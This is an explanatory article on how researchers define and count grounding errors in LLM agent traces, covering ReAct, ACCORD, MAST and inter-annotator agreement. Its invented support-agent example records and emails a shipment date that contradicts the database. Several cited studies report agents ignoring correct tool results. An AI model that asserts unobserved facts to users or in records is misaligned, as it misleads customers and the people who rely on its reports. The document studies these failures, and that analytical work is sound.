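# Measuring grounding errors in AI agent runs: failure taxonomies, step-level benchmarks and LLM judges

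## Grounding errors and how agent runs are labelled

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools such as a search engine, a database, a web browser or an email account. The model receives a task, then calls tools and reads their results until it gives a final answer. It sometimes states or does things that the tool results do not support. These are grounding errors, which researchers have also called hallucinations, fabrications and unfaithful actions. To estimate how common these errors are, researchers read recorded runs and mark where the errors occur. They differ considerably in what they count as an error and what they divide the count by.

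### The agent loop

Most of the agents in these studies follow a pattern introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which compared it with plain step-by-step reasoning. At each step, the model chooses its next action based on a context that holds all the actions and observations so far. An action, such as a database query, reaches something outside the model and returns an observation. ReAct adds thoughts, which are passages of free text that the model writes between actions. A thought has no effect outside the model and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences every later step. In a blog post on the same work, Yao and Cao (2022) describe a text game in which the agent had to fetch a keychain and failed because of a single hallucinated thought. When a person edited that thought and a later one, the agent finished the task.

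An invented run shows the loop. A shop's support agent gets the request "When did Ms Ortiz's order ship? Let her know."

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the order number. | Find orders for Ortiz | order 4471 |
| 2 | Now the shipping record. | Look up order 4471 | status: pending, ship date: none |
| 3 | It shipped on 3 May. I'll put that on file. | Add note to order 4471: "shipped 3 May" | note saved: "shipped 3 May" |
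| 4 | The customer should know. | Email Ortiz: "Your order shipped on 3 May." | email sent |
| 5 | Done. | Final answer: "Order 4471 shipped on 3 May. I have told the customer." | (none) |

Every tool worked, but the agent made its first error at step 3, when it wrote down a shipment that was not in the record it had just read.

### A definition

Write o₀ for the user's request and o₁, o₂ and so on for the observations that follow. The evidence set at step t is then

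Eₜ = {o₀, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁}

and step t contains a grounding error if its thought, action or answer includes a claim, value or entity that is neither contained in Eₜ nor follows from it. The set stops at t − 1 because the observation of step t arrives only after the agent has written the step. The idea of an evidence set comes from Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, whose own definition of hallucination is wider and also takes in breaches of the task instructions and of an agent's assigned role.

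At step 3 the evidence set holds the request, the order number and the pending record. "It shipped on 3 May" does not follow from these, so step 3 contains a grounding error. Step 4 does too, because the agent asserts what it writes in an email. *ACCORD* (2026) calls actions of this kind "overlooked" failures, in which the agent changes something in the world in a way that contradicts information already in its context. An action can also go wrong because it rests on a false assumption. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its click on the second colleague's name failed, so the screen still showed the chat with the first, and the agent sent the second colleague's password to the first.

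This definition depends mainly on the phrase "follows from", which is less exact than it looks. Plans and guesses assert little, so "it may have shipped" should not get the same label as "it shipped". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about extracting claims from text. Arithmetic errors are hard to classify. If an agent reads "shipped 3 May, delivery in seven days" and promises delivery on 11 May, the promise does not follow from the evidence. A strict reader will call this a grounding error, but many annotators would label it faulty reasoning. Ordinary background knowledge also makes the definition hard to apply, because almost every inference uses some.

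One solution is a rule that a program can check without judgement. *AgentLTL* (2026) treats grounding as a constraint on the trace: every entity in the final answer must appear in an earlier tool output. But as stated, this rule would pass the answer in the order run. The string "3 May" is in an earlier tool output by step 5 because the note-taking tool echoed the agent's own words at step 3. A human annotator would presumably recognise that the echo isn't evidence of a shipment, but only if instructed to check where an observation's content came from.

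An evidence set can also contradict itself. If the agent had looked up the order again an hour later and read "shipped 4 May", the set would contain both "pending" and "shipped". In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that any use of the word "hallucination" presupposes three choices: what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For agent runs, a natural conflict rule is that the latest reading of a record replaces earlier ones. Few readers would dispute this rule, but it has to be stated explicitly.

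### Contradiction, invention and bad data

An ungrounded statement may contradict the evidence or add something the evidence doesn't cover. Research on automatic summarization made this distinction first. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if the summary misrepresents material from the document and "extrinsic" if it adds material that the document lacks. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines both terms by comparing the output with the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the first Ebola vaccine's approval to 2021 but the article gives 2019. Extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source, and may well be true.

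In the order run, the agent's "shipped" contradicts the tool's "pending". The date, "3 May", is harder to classify. Someone will call it invented if they read "ship date: none" as an empty field, but a contradiction if they read it as saying that no shipment has happened. If the tool had returned only "status: shipped", the date would clearly be invented.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, divide the ground by what the agent did with its input. They speak of fabrication when an agent asserts an unobserved fact or result, and of a fault of integration when it misreads or drops an observation it had. Step 3 fits both descriptions. They added a short decision tree to force a choice, since annotators in their pilot disagreed about which kind of fault they were looking at. Their results also show that the distinction shifts as a run goes on. In 68 of the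 95 failed runs in their sample, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, yet in only 32 was that evidence already there when the error entered. In the other 36 it came later. An invention can therefore become a contradiction simply because the agent repeats it after the contrary observation has arrived. (Anthropic's model Claude did the labelling, and Wang, Wen and colleagues give no figure for agreement with human annotators.)

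An agent that faithfully repeats a false tool result has not made a grounding error. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, give the example of an agent asked which store had the highest revenue. The source table lists Store B, with $450,000, but the experimenters alter the tool's output to attach that amount to Store A, without any warning. If the agent answers "Store A", its answer is factually wrong but consistent with the output it was shown. *ParaAgent* (2026) includes this rule in the instructions for its LLM judge: "Wrong or incomplete tool results may still be reported faithfully as returned." Grounding in this sense is faithfulness, which *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines as consistency with a given source, as opposed to factuality, which is correspondence with the real world. A count of grounding errors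 therefore does not show whether a good agent should have suspected the result and checked it.

### Right answers with errors, wrong answers without

If order 4471 really did leave the warehouse on 3 May and the database was out of date, the email is true, but step 3 is still just as ungrounded.

Such cases are common. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 220 tasks and listed, for each task, the information an agent would have to see on screen to justify an answer. One agent, asked what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, replied that WebMD recognizes it as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. The page it had reached was a list of loosely related search hits, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on it. For the strongest agent in the study, built on Google's Gemini, 83.2% of runs counted as task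 successes, but in about two in five of those successes (34.5% of all runs) the agent had either not seen the required evidence or made claims that went beyond it.

"Success" here means that the answer appeared to complete the task, which is a weaker standard than correctness. Nam and colleagues also concede that their strict criterion may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used question sets with reference answers and found at least one harmful error in 36.9% of successful runs and 97.3% of failed ones. These errors include miscalculations and badly chosen searches as well as unsupported claims, so 36.9% overstates the share of right answers with a grounding error in the narrow sense. Even so, both studies are strong evidence that the share is substantial.

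A run can also fail without a grounding error. The agent that names Store A gives a wrong answer but makes no grounding error. The same is true of an agent whose search returns nothing and which truthfully reports this. Under the *ParaAgent* instructions, that report is faithful even though the task is not done. Agents also make bad decisions when they have good information. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 40 of the 95 failures they studied to such decisions, though later steps in those runs may also contain ungrounded claims.

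A definition that ties the label to the outcome misses all this. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as hallucinated exactly when its final answer differs from the reference answer. By that rule, the lucky 3 May email is not a hallucination and the Store A answer is. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, but this is hard to maintain because they define "wrong" as leading to an unwanted result.

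### Labelling a run

Annotators work from the trace, the logged record of the run, and the error rate they report depends heavily on the unit they label. In the order run, one false date gives a rate of one in one if they label whole runs, three in five if they label steps, and one in five if they mark only the step where the date first appears. Logging software often records each model call and each tool call as a separate span, which would give nine spans here, and the agent writes the false date in three of them.

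The meaning of "span" also varies. Wang, Feng and colleagues use it for a longer stretch of work with one local goal. They start a new span when the agent changes its search target, candidates or criterion, and they keep retries and reworded queries in the same span. Runs in their benchmark average about twelve such spans.

Annotators then need to know whether they may assign more than one label. Yao and colleagues gave each of their 200 hand-read runs a single label. Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded one primary fault per run and allowed a second if it was causally independent, which they found in 34 of the 95 runs. If step 3 is both a contradiction and an invention, an annotator limited to one label has to choose between them, and the statistics omit the other. Allowing several labels keeps both, but the percentages for the different types no longer add up to 100.

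The definitions and the rules for borderline cases go into a codebook. Wang, Wen and colleagues tried a first version of theirs on 20 traces and found 14 points where its vocabulary did not fit the traces, such as runs with a correct answer but a faulty process. Exclusions matter as much as the definitions. Wang, Feng and colleagues do not mark failed searches, tentative hypotheses or mistakes from which the agent recovers. If the order agent had corrected its date before sending the email, they would probably have marked nothing, although step 3 would still be ungrounded by the evidence-set definition. *ParaAgent* counts an answer as faithful by default if it makes no material claim based on tool results, so an agent that refuses often will look well grounded.

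Ideally, two or more people label the same runs independently and then settle their differences. In *AgentHallu*, annotators initially agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of runs, on the category in 81.9% and on the responsible step in 77.9%. The first figure is high because, under that study's definition, annotators only have to compare the final answer with the reference. Many studies use LLMs to help with labelling because of the cost. Wang, Feng and colleagues had two models propose candidate errors, which human experts then accepted, revised or rejected while viewing the whole run. This finds more errors, but the experts' labels are no longer fully independent because they start from the same proposals.

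Other studies use an LLM judge, a model prompted with the criteria and the trace, to label runs. Nam and colleagues had their judge first list the evidence visible in the screenshots, then check the agent's claims against that list. Depending on the length of the run, it agreed with human annotators in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked from the images directly. However, the judge can omit evidence from its list. In one case, it left out a detail in a product photo that supported the agent's answer, so it could not verify the claim.

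The usual measure of agreement between two labellers, human or machine, is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement is misleading when a label is rare, because labellers who rarely use it will agree on almost every run by leaving it off. If each labeller flags 5 runs in 100 and they never flag the same one, they agree on 90% of runs. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero.

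Fine distinctions between labels can also lower kappa. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied how agents react to faulty tool results, starting with three codes: the agent did not react, it acknowledged a problem, or it noticed something odd and explained it away. He coded 100 runs by hand without seeing the LLM judge's labels, and kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.47. Most of the disagreements were runs that he had coded as acknowledgement and the judge as explaining away. Merging the codes into a yes-or-no question, whether the agent treated the result as a problem, raised agreement to 85.9% and kappa to 0.69. Kraishan bases his findings only on the merged labels.

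## Hand-labelled error counts for single agents, from ReAct onward

The paper that introduced ReAct contains one of the earliest hand counts of agent errors. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs and attributed none of their agent's failures to hallucination. The sample is small, and the paper gives enough detail to redo the arithmetic and question some of the labels.

### The 2022 comparison

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools. Both methods used Google's PaLM-540B language model without further training. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and the model saw only the question. The ReAct agent could search for a page title, which returned the first five sentences of the page or a list of five similar titles. It could also look up a string within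 the page, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these tools weak so that the model would have to reason in words about what to retrieve next. The ReAct prompt contained six handwritten worked examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt used the same examples without the actions and observations.

ReAct and chain-of-thought scored about the same. ReAct got 27.4% of questions right and chain-of-thought got 29.4%, where an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference string. To find out whether the methods failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues randomly drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each and gave every run one label.

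| Answer | Label | Definition | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True positive | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct | False positive | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Incorrect | Reasoning error | Wrong reasoning, including failure to escape repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect | Search result error | Search returned nothing, or nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
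| Incorrect | Hallucination | Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect | Label ambiguity | Right answer that did not match the reference precisely | 29% | 28% |

Yao and colleagues concluded that access to Wikipedia made ReAct "more grounded, fact-driven, and trustworthy" but made its reasoning less flexible. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they write that ReAct "overcomes issues of hallucination". Results on a second benchmark, FEVER, are consistent with this conclusion. In FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, and true and false claims often differ only in a small factual detail. ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%.

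### Redoing the arithmetic

Half the sampled runs were correct by design, against fewer than a third of all runs. An estimate for all runs therefore has to weight each percentage by the method's accuracy:

ReAct: 0.274 × 6% + 0.726 × 0% ≈ 1.6%

Chain-of-thought: 0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56% ≈ 44%

Fifty runs is a small sample for estimating a rate near zero. If the true share of hallucinations among failed runs were p, the chance of finding none in 50 failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 7%. A count of zero is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share of up to about 7%. The overall difference between the two methods remains large even if every share sits at the end of its 95% interval that brings them closest together, with ReAct below 10% and chain-of-thought above 30%.

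The gap among correct answers is much weaker evidence because it comes from three ReAct runs and seven chain-of-thought runs. If the two methods had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 32% of the time. Yao and colleagues call the chain-of-thought rate "much higher", but the sample is too small to support that.

Label ambiguity is a large category for both methods. Counting these answers as correct would raise ReAct's accuracy to about 48% and chain-of-thought's to about 49%. It would also increase hallucination's share of the remaining failures, to 28 of 36 for chain-of-thought. Some reference answers were out of date. One question asks about the size of a hotel that had grown since the benchmark was created, and only ReAct found the current figure.

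The failure percentages for ReAct add up to 99% and don't correspond to whole runs out of 50 (they would be 23.5, 11.5 and 14.5), while those for chain-of-thought do (8, 28 and 14). The March 2023 version of the paper has the same figures and no explanation. A sample of 51 ReAct failures, split 24, 12 and 15, would produce exactly these percentages if the decimals were cut off instead of rounded. That is only a guess, and it doesn't affect the reported 0%.

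### What "0% hallucination" covers

"Hallucination" means something different for each method. A chain-of-thought run has no observations apart from the question, so every fact the model recalls from memory is ungrounded in the evidence-set sense, whether true or false. Yao and colleagues evidently did not use that definition, or they would have marked nearly all the chain-of-thought runs as hallucinated. In their printed example, a run dates the first issue of a scientific journal to 1916, but the reference answer is 1909. For chain-of-thought, then, the label mostly means a factual error. The fall from 56% to 0% is good evidence that a model with a search tool rarely fails by making up facts from memory, but it does not show whether the model reads its search results correctly.

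In one of the three ReAct false positives, the question was whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first. The agent searched for "San Marco", got a passage about a district of Venice, noted that it was a district, and moved on. Its search for "About Time" found no page of that name and returned a list of similar titles. The agent then wrote "About Time is a 2013 film. So San Marco came out first." Its answer, San Marco, was correct, but the agent reached it by comparing a district of Venice with a film.

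If About Time had been the older game, the same run would have given a wrong answer, and the annotator would have had four labels to choose from instead of two. "Search result error" would fit because neither search returned anything useful, and "reasoning error" would fit because the conclusion does not follow. "Hallucination" would also fit, but the annotator could record only one label. When the answer is correct, a faulty run can only be labelled a false positive. This difference in labelling may be why ReAct has three hallucinated runs among its successes and none among its failures, although with numbers this small it could also be chance.

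Two chain-of-thought examples suggest that the labels depended on the outcome. In one, the model recalled that Vanderbilt University dates from 1873 and Emory from 1836, concluded that Vanderbilt came first, and then correctly answered "Emory". In the other, it recalled that the basketball player Danny Green was born in 1987 and James Worthy in 1961, and concluded that Green was older. The model mistook the later year for the earlier one in both runs, but Yao and colleagues list the first run as a false positive, which they define as hallucinated reasoning or facts, and the second as a reasoning error.

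A failure classed as label ambiguity can hide a grounding error. One question asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an economics experiment in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. The ReAct agent looked up the psychologist Amos Tversky and answered "Israeli". The reference answer was "Israel-American", so Yao and colleagues treat this as a right answer that failed the string match. But Daniel Kahneman, Tversky's longtime collaborator, developed the game. The printed example omits one step, and unless that step linked Tversky to the game, the agent invented the connection.

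Elsewhere, Yao and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly. In a household text game, an agent without thoughts keeps acting as if a sink held a pepper shaker that isn't there, and they call its moves "hallucinating actions". They also blame a hallucinated thought for ReAct's failed keychain run. The zero therefore applies only to HotpotQA and to the label as they used it there.

Yao and colleagues do not report how many of ReAct's reasoning errors were misread observations. Some probably were not, since the printed example is an agent that looks up the cast of the musical *Hairspray* one actor at a time, and Yao and colleagues say that ReAct often got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. The overall rate stays at 1.6% if no reasoning error involved a misread observation, and rises to about 36% if all of them did. The true figure is presumably well below 36%, but the range cannot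 be narrowed from the published table. Yao and colleagues also do not state, in the main text or in the appendix of examples, who assigned the labels or how often two readers agreed.

### ReAct runs with a newer model

No published study appears to have repeated the HotpotQA count with a recent model. The closest is *ACCORD*, from June 2026, which sorts failed runs of a ReAct agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It uses 30 randomly chosen failures from each of two benchmarks, AppWorld and ALFWorld. In AppWorld, the agent writes code that operates simulated everyday apps such as email and online shopping. ALFWorld is the household text game from the ReAct paper.

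| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked: the agent had the information and acted against it | 10 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Incomplete: the agent acted without getting the information | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Other | 9 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, rather than a person, labelled the AppWorld failures. It read each run with a report on which checks had failed, then chose a main cause from a list of seven. Unlike the 2022 labels, the list distinguishes agents that fetched the right data but ignored the part that mattered from agents that saw everything they needed but reasoned badly. "Incomplete" includes runs in which the agent assumed a name or identifier it had never seen, such as a field called "card_id" when the real name was "payment_card_id". The evidence-set definition counts this as an invention, so the number of AppWorld failures caused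 by a grounding error is between 10 and 21 of 30. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the lower figure is 17% to 53%.

A script assigned the ALFWorld labels by checking how far each run got: whether the agent saw the object, picked it up, cleaned or heated it if necessary, and put it in the right place. If the agent saw enough of the objects it needed but missed a later stage, the script labelled the failure "overlooked". An agent that found the mug with its last permitted move would get this label even though it had overlooked nothing. The 20 of 30 is therefore better understood as the share of failures that came after the agent had found what it was looking for.

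An experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence that these gaps matter. Before each action that would change something, a second agent searched the run and the environment for relevant facts and blocked the action if it conflicted with them. The main agent was also told to explore before acting. Together these changes raised task completion on AppWorld's harder test set from 42.0% to 62.6%. A simpler method, having the agent refine its own proposed actions, lowered completion on the easier set from 63.7% to 60.1%, so extra scrutiny alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Many of the original failures must have involved information the agent lacked or had not used, though the experiment does not separate the two.

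### Correct tool results that models ignore

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a program's output is usually either right or wrong. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters that write Python code while solving a problem and receive its output. Their main example asks for a², where a is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is

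u + (½u − 9)² = ¼u² − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's code returned 17. Its own reasoning had given 18, and it answered 18.

Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the errors for every model on every dataset they examined, across four models and four datasets. In their related audit of more than 32,000 runs, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40% to 60% of wrong answers. The model kept its own conclusion in over half of the conflicts. These conflicts arose in ordinary runs, whereas some benchmarks create them on purpose.

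An LLM did the labelling, and Xu and colleagues report no check against human labels. For the "Tool Ignored" label, the judge receives the problem, the reference answer and the model's response, and decides only whether the code's output was correct. Xu and colleagues apparently infer that the model ignored the output if the output was correct but the model's answer was wrong.

The inference will usually be sound, since a model that accepted the right number would have reported it. But it can fail if the code computed an intermediate quantity correctly and the model made a mistake in a later step, or if the model gave the right answer in a form that the grader rejected. The second problem, label ambiguity, is probably smaller here than on HotpotQA because mathematical answers are easier to match than names and nationalities.

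A type of error that makes up 15% of errors can also occur in only a small share of runs. ToRL-7B, one of the models in the study, solves 82.2% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and 43.3% of those in AIME24, a set of competition problems. If ignored tool results made up 15% of its errors on each benchmark, they would occur in 2.7% of its MATH-500 runs and 8.5% of its AIME24 runs.

A tool's output can be wrong because the model wrote the code that produced it. The prompt for SimpleTIR, another of the models, describes the result as something "you can choose to believe or not believe". Xu and colleagues measured how confident the model was in each piece of code, using the probabilities it assigned to its own tokens. When confidence was above a threshold, they inserted a sentence telling the model to believe the result, and when it was below, they inserted one telling the model to reconsider.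 Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of "Tool Ignored" errors fell. When they set the threshold so low that the model trusted everything, accuracy dropped significantly. Models do throw away correct results, but a good part of their distrust seems justified.

### Where other schemes put a misread result

A failure count can include misread observations only if annotators have a label for them. Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) use one in *ARCHER*, where they train small models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator and inspect runs by hand. They label a run "wrong after correct tool" if the calculator call and its result were both correct but the model misused the result. This label is separate from "reasoning error". The San Marco run would still be hard to classify, because its searches worked as intended but returned pages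 about the wrong things.

Dixit and colleagues also use two samples. They take error proportions from a plain random sample, and use a second sample, balanced by correctness, need for the calculator and length of reasoning, to help find different kinds of failure. The ReAct sample resembles the second because it is split evenly between right and wrong answers, so its percentages need reweighting before they can be applied to runs in general.

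Other schemes group grounding errors with unrelated failures, so a grounding rate can't be calculated from their counts. *SING* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, assigns each failed run to exactly one category. Its "tool-use error" category covers misinterpreted tool output as well as malformed requests and calls in the wrong order. Runs in which the agent retrieved a fact but left it out of its answer are counted under "reasoning / other", along with timeouts and server failures.

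*EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer using first-person video. Its "perception" category covers behaviour that contradicts frames the agent has already received, but is limited to visual properties. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels individual steps and defines hallucination as false or fabricated information in the agent's reasoning. Its annotators sometimes could not tell whether a failure came from bad reasoning or from an uninformative tool result, which is also the difficulty with the San Marco run. They discussed these cases until they agreed.

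| Study | Where a misread or ignored tool result goes | Labels allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | No label of its own; "reasoning error" or "hallucination" | One per run |
| *ACCORD* (AppWorld) | "Read but overlooked" | Several per run, one of them primary |
| *SING* | Within "tool-use error" | One per run |
| Dixit and colleagues | "Wrong after correct tool" | One primary, one optional secondary |
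| *EgoUseBench* | "Perception", for visual evidence only | One per run, the earliest uncorrected error |
| *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* | Probably "hallucination in reasoning content" | One or more per step |

An error type can be undercounted even when it has its own label. Dixit and colleagues give the primary label to the earliest dominant cause. If a model enters the wrong expression into the calculator and later misreads another result, the run's primary label is "wrong tool input", and the misreading is recorded only if the annotator adds a secondary label.

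### Small samples and unclear labels

More runs would settle some of the questions about the ReAct count. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 6% and 14%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 220 correct runs per method. Lowering the upper limit on the hallucination rate from 7% to 1% when none are observed requires about 370 failed runs, all free of hallucinations. Reading that many runs is feasible on HotpotQA, where Yao and colleagues stopped the agent after seven steps, but is much more work on AppWorld, where the ReAct agent in *ACCORD* had read data an average of 24 times by its tenth write.

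Fifty runs were enough to establish a difference as large as zero against 28, and are few enough to publish in full, which would let other people check the labels. Readers can question the San Marco and dictator game runs only because Yao and colleagues printed them. A larger sample would not clarify what "reasoning error" means, just as 32,000 runs do not make up for a prompt with no question about whether the model ignored its tool. If the original runs still exist, the most useful check on the 2022 count would be to reread the two dozen or so labelled "reasoning error" and mark those in which the model misstates an observation.

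## Failure taxonomies built by reading multi-agent runs

Yao and colleagues had no separate label for a misread observation, so their table does not show how often their agent misread one. Researchers can reduce this problem by reading runs first and building the list of error types from what they find. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known list of this kind, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST covers systems in which several LLM agents work on one task by exchanging messages, often in assigned roles such as planner or tester. It has 14 error types, called failure modes, and does not include hallucination among them.

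### How MAST was made

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 150 traces from five open-source systems, at least 30 from each. In MetaGPT and ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. HyperAgent repairs faulty code. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs agents that each specialise in one app. AG2 is a general framework, which the team ran on school mathematics problems. The traces average over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading them.

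Annotators used grounded theory, a method from qualitative social research that derives categories from the material instead of testing a prior hypothesis. They marked passages where something had gone wrong, gave each a provisional code, and compared every new code with the existing ones. They stopped at theoretical saturation, when further traces yielded nothing new, and then grouped the codes into a draft taxonomy.

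Three annotators tested the draft by separately labelling five traces. They hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.24. They then went through the traces together until they agreed on whether each mode was present in each trace, rewording definitions and adding, deleting, splitting or merging modes as they went. In a second round, on five new traces, average kappa was 0.92 at the first attempt. A third round, on five more, gave 0.84.

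### What a kappa of 0.88 shows

The paper's headline figure is a kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces. This equals the mean of the second and third rounds, which together covered ten traces. Including the first round would lower the mean to 0.67.

Leaving out the first round is reasonable because the annotators were still writing the definitions. In later rounds, they labelled the traces before discussing them, so those scores are better evidence than agreement reached through discussion. The scores show that, after the earlier discussions, the three annotators interpreted the definitions similarly on new runs. They also did so on new systems, with a kappa of 0.79 on runs from OpenManus and Magentic-One, which were not used to build the list, and no further changes to the definitions.

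But these people had written the definitions and had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. Someone who has only the written definitions may interpret them differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases from teams of forecasting agents. One case, in which the agents' estimates settled on a midpoint, fits no mode cleanly. The paper assigns it to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target, but MAST defines mode 2.4 as information withholding. One error proves little, but agreement among the people who wrote the definitions can't rule out errors like this by other readers.

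Ten traces are also too few to test the rare modes. With 14 modes, each annotator made 140 yes-or-no decisions in the last two rounds. If each trace contained about three modes, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to roughly six disagreements between two annotators. Nearly all the information about agreement then comes from the common modes, and a mode that accounts for one label in 50 would appear less than once, on average, in the whole sample.

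Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that a label identifies the real cause of a failure. If three annotators have all learned to label an invented result as "premature termination", they will agree perfectly, even though the label doesn't describe what went wrong.

### The fourteen modes and their shares

The final version of the paper, from October 2025, reports how often each of the 14 failure modes occurs in 1,642 traces. An LLM judge did most of the labelling, after reaching a kappa of 0.77 against the human annotators. The March and April 2025 versions each give an earlier set of frequencies for the same modes.

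| Mode | Meaning | March (150+ traces) | April (200+ traces) | October (1,642 traces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **37.2%** | **41.8%** | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | Breaks the task's requirements | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | Steps outside its assigned role | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Redoes finished steps | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
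| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Loses earlier context | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Fails to notice that the task is done | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **31.4%** | **36.9%** | **32.3%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | Restarts the dialogue without reason | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | Goes ahead on a wrong assumption | 2.1% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
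| 2.3 Task derailment | Drifts from the goal | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | Does not pass on what others need | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | Disregards a colleague's message | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | Reasons one way and acts another | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **31.4%** | **21.3%** | **23.5%** |
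| 3.1 Premature termination | Stops before the goal is met | 8.6% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Leaves out checks | 9.2% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | Checks, but wrongly | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

A run can show several modes, but each column adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the figures are shares of all labels, not of runs. The April percentages, which have two decimals in the original, all correspond to whole numbers of labels out of 601, or about three labels per run across a little over 200 traces. Reasoning–action mismatch accounts for 84 of the 601. If the labellers counted a mode at most once per run, this mismatch occurred in around 40% of runs, nearly three times its share of labels.

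The same arithmetic gives 382 labels for March and shows that the small categories are unstable. "Ignored other agent's input" fell from 18 labels to one, while "fail to ask for clarification" rose from 8 to 70. Between the two counts, Cemri and colleagues added two systems and used the LLM judge for traces that people had not labelled, and either change could have shifted the shares. The systems also fail in different ways. AppWorld has many premature terminations and OpenManus has much repetition, so a different selection of systems would give a different table even if every label were correct.

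The list had already changed before that. An earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, has 18 modes in four groups: specification ambiguities and misalignment, organizational breakdowns, inter-agent conflict and coordination gaps, and weak verification and quality control. By March the taxonomy was called MASFT and had 14 modes in three groups of nearly equal size, as Gradient Flow's *Why Your Multi-Agent AI Keeps Failing* reported at the time. The group for organizational breakdowns was gone. The first of the three groups was called "specification and system design", then "specification issues", and finally "system design issues", the name in the abstract of the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Its modes stayed the same. The last name implies more plainly than the others that the people who built the system are at fault, although a weak model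 could equally well cause modes such as step repetition.

### Where grounding errors end up

Three modes seem to be the natural categories for grounding errors: reasoning–action mismatch (13.2% of labels), ignored input (1.9%) and incorrect verification (9.1%). Together they make up 24.2% of labels, but that total is neither an estimate of grounding errors nor an upper limit on them.

The order run from the first section shows why. The agent read "pending", wrote "It shipped on 3 May", and acted on what it had written. Its actions matched its reasoning, so mode 2.6 does not apply. Mode 2.5 does not apply on a literal reading, because the agent ignored a database rather than another agent. It made no check, so there was no incorrect verification. An annotator might choose "no or incomplete verification", or might find no suitable label. Conversely, an agent can show a reasoning–action mismatch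 without asserting anything false, for example by correctly concluding that it should search again and then submitting its answer anyway.

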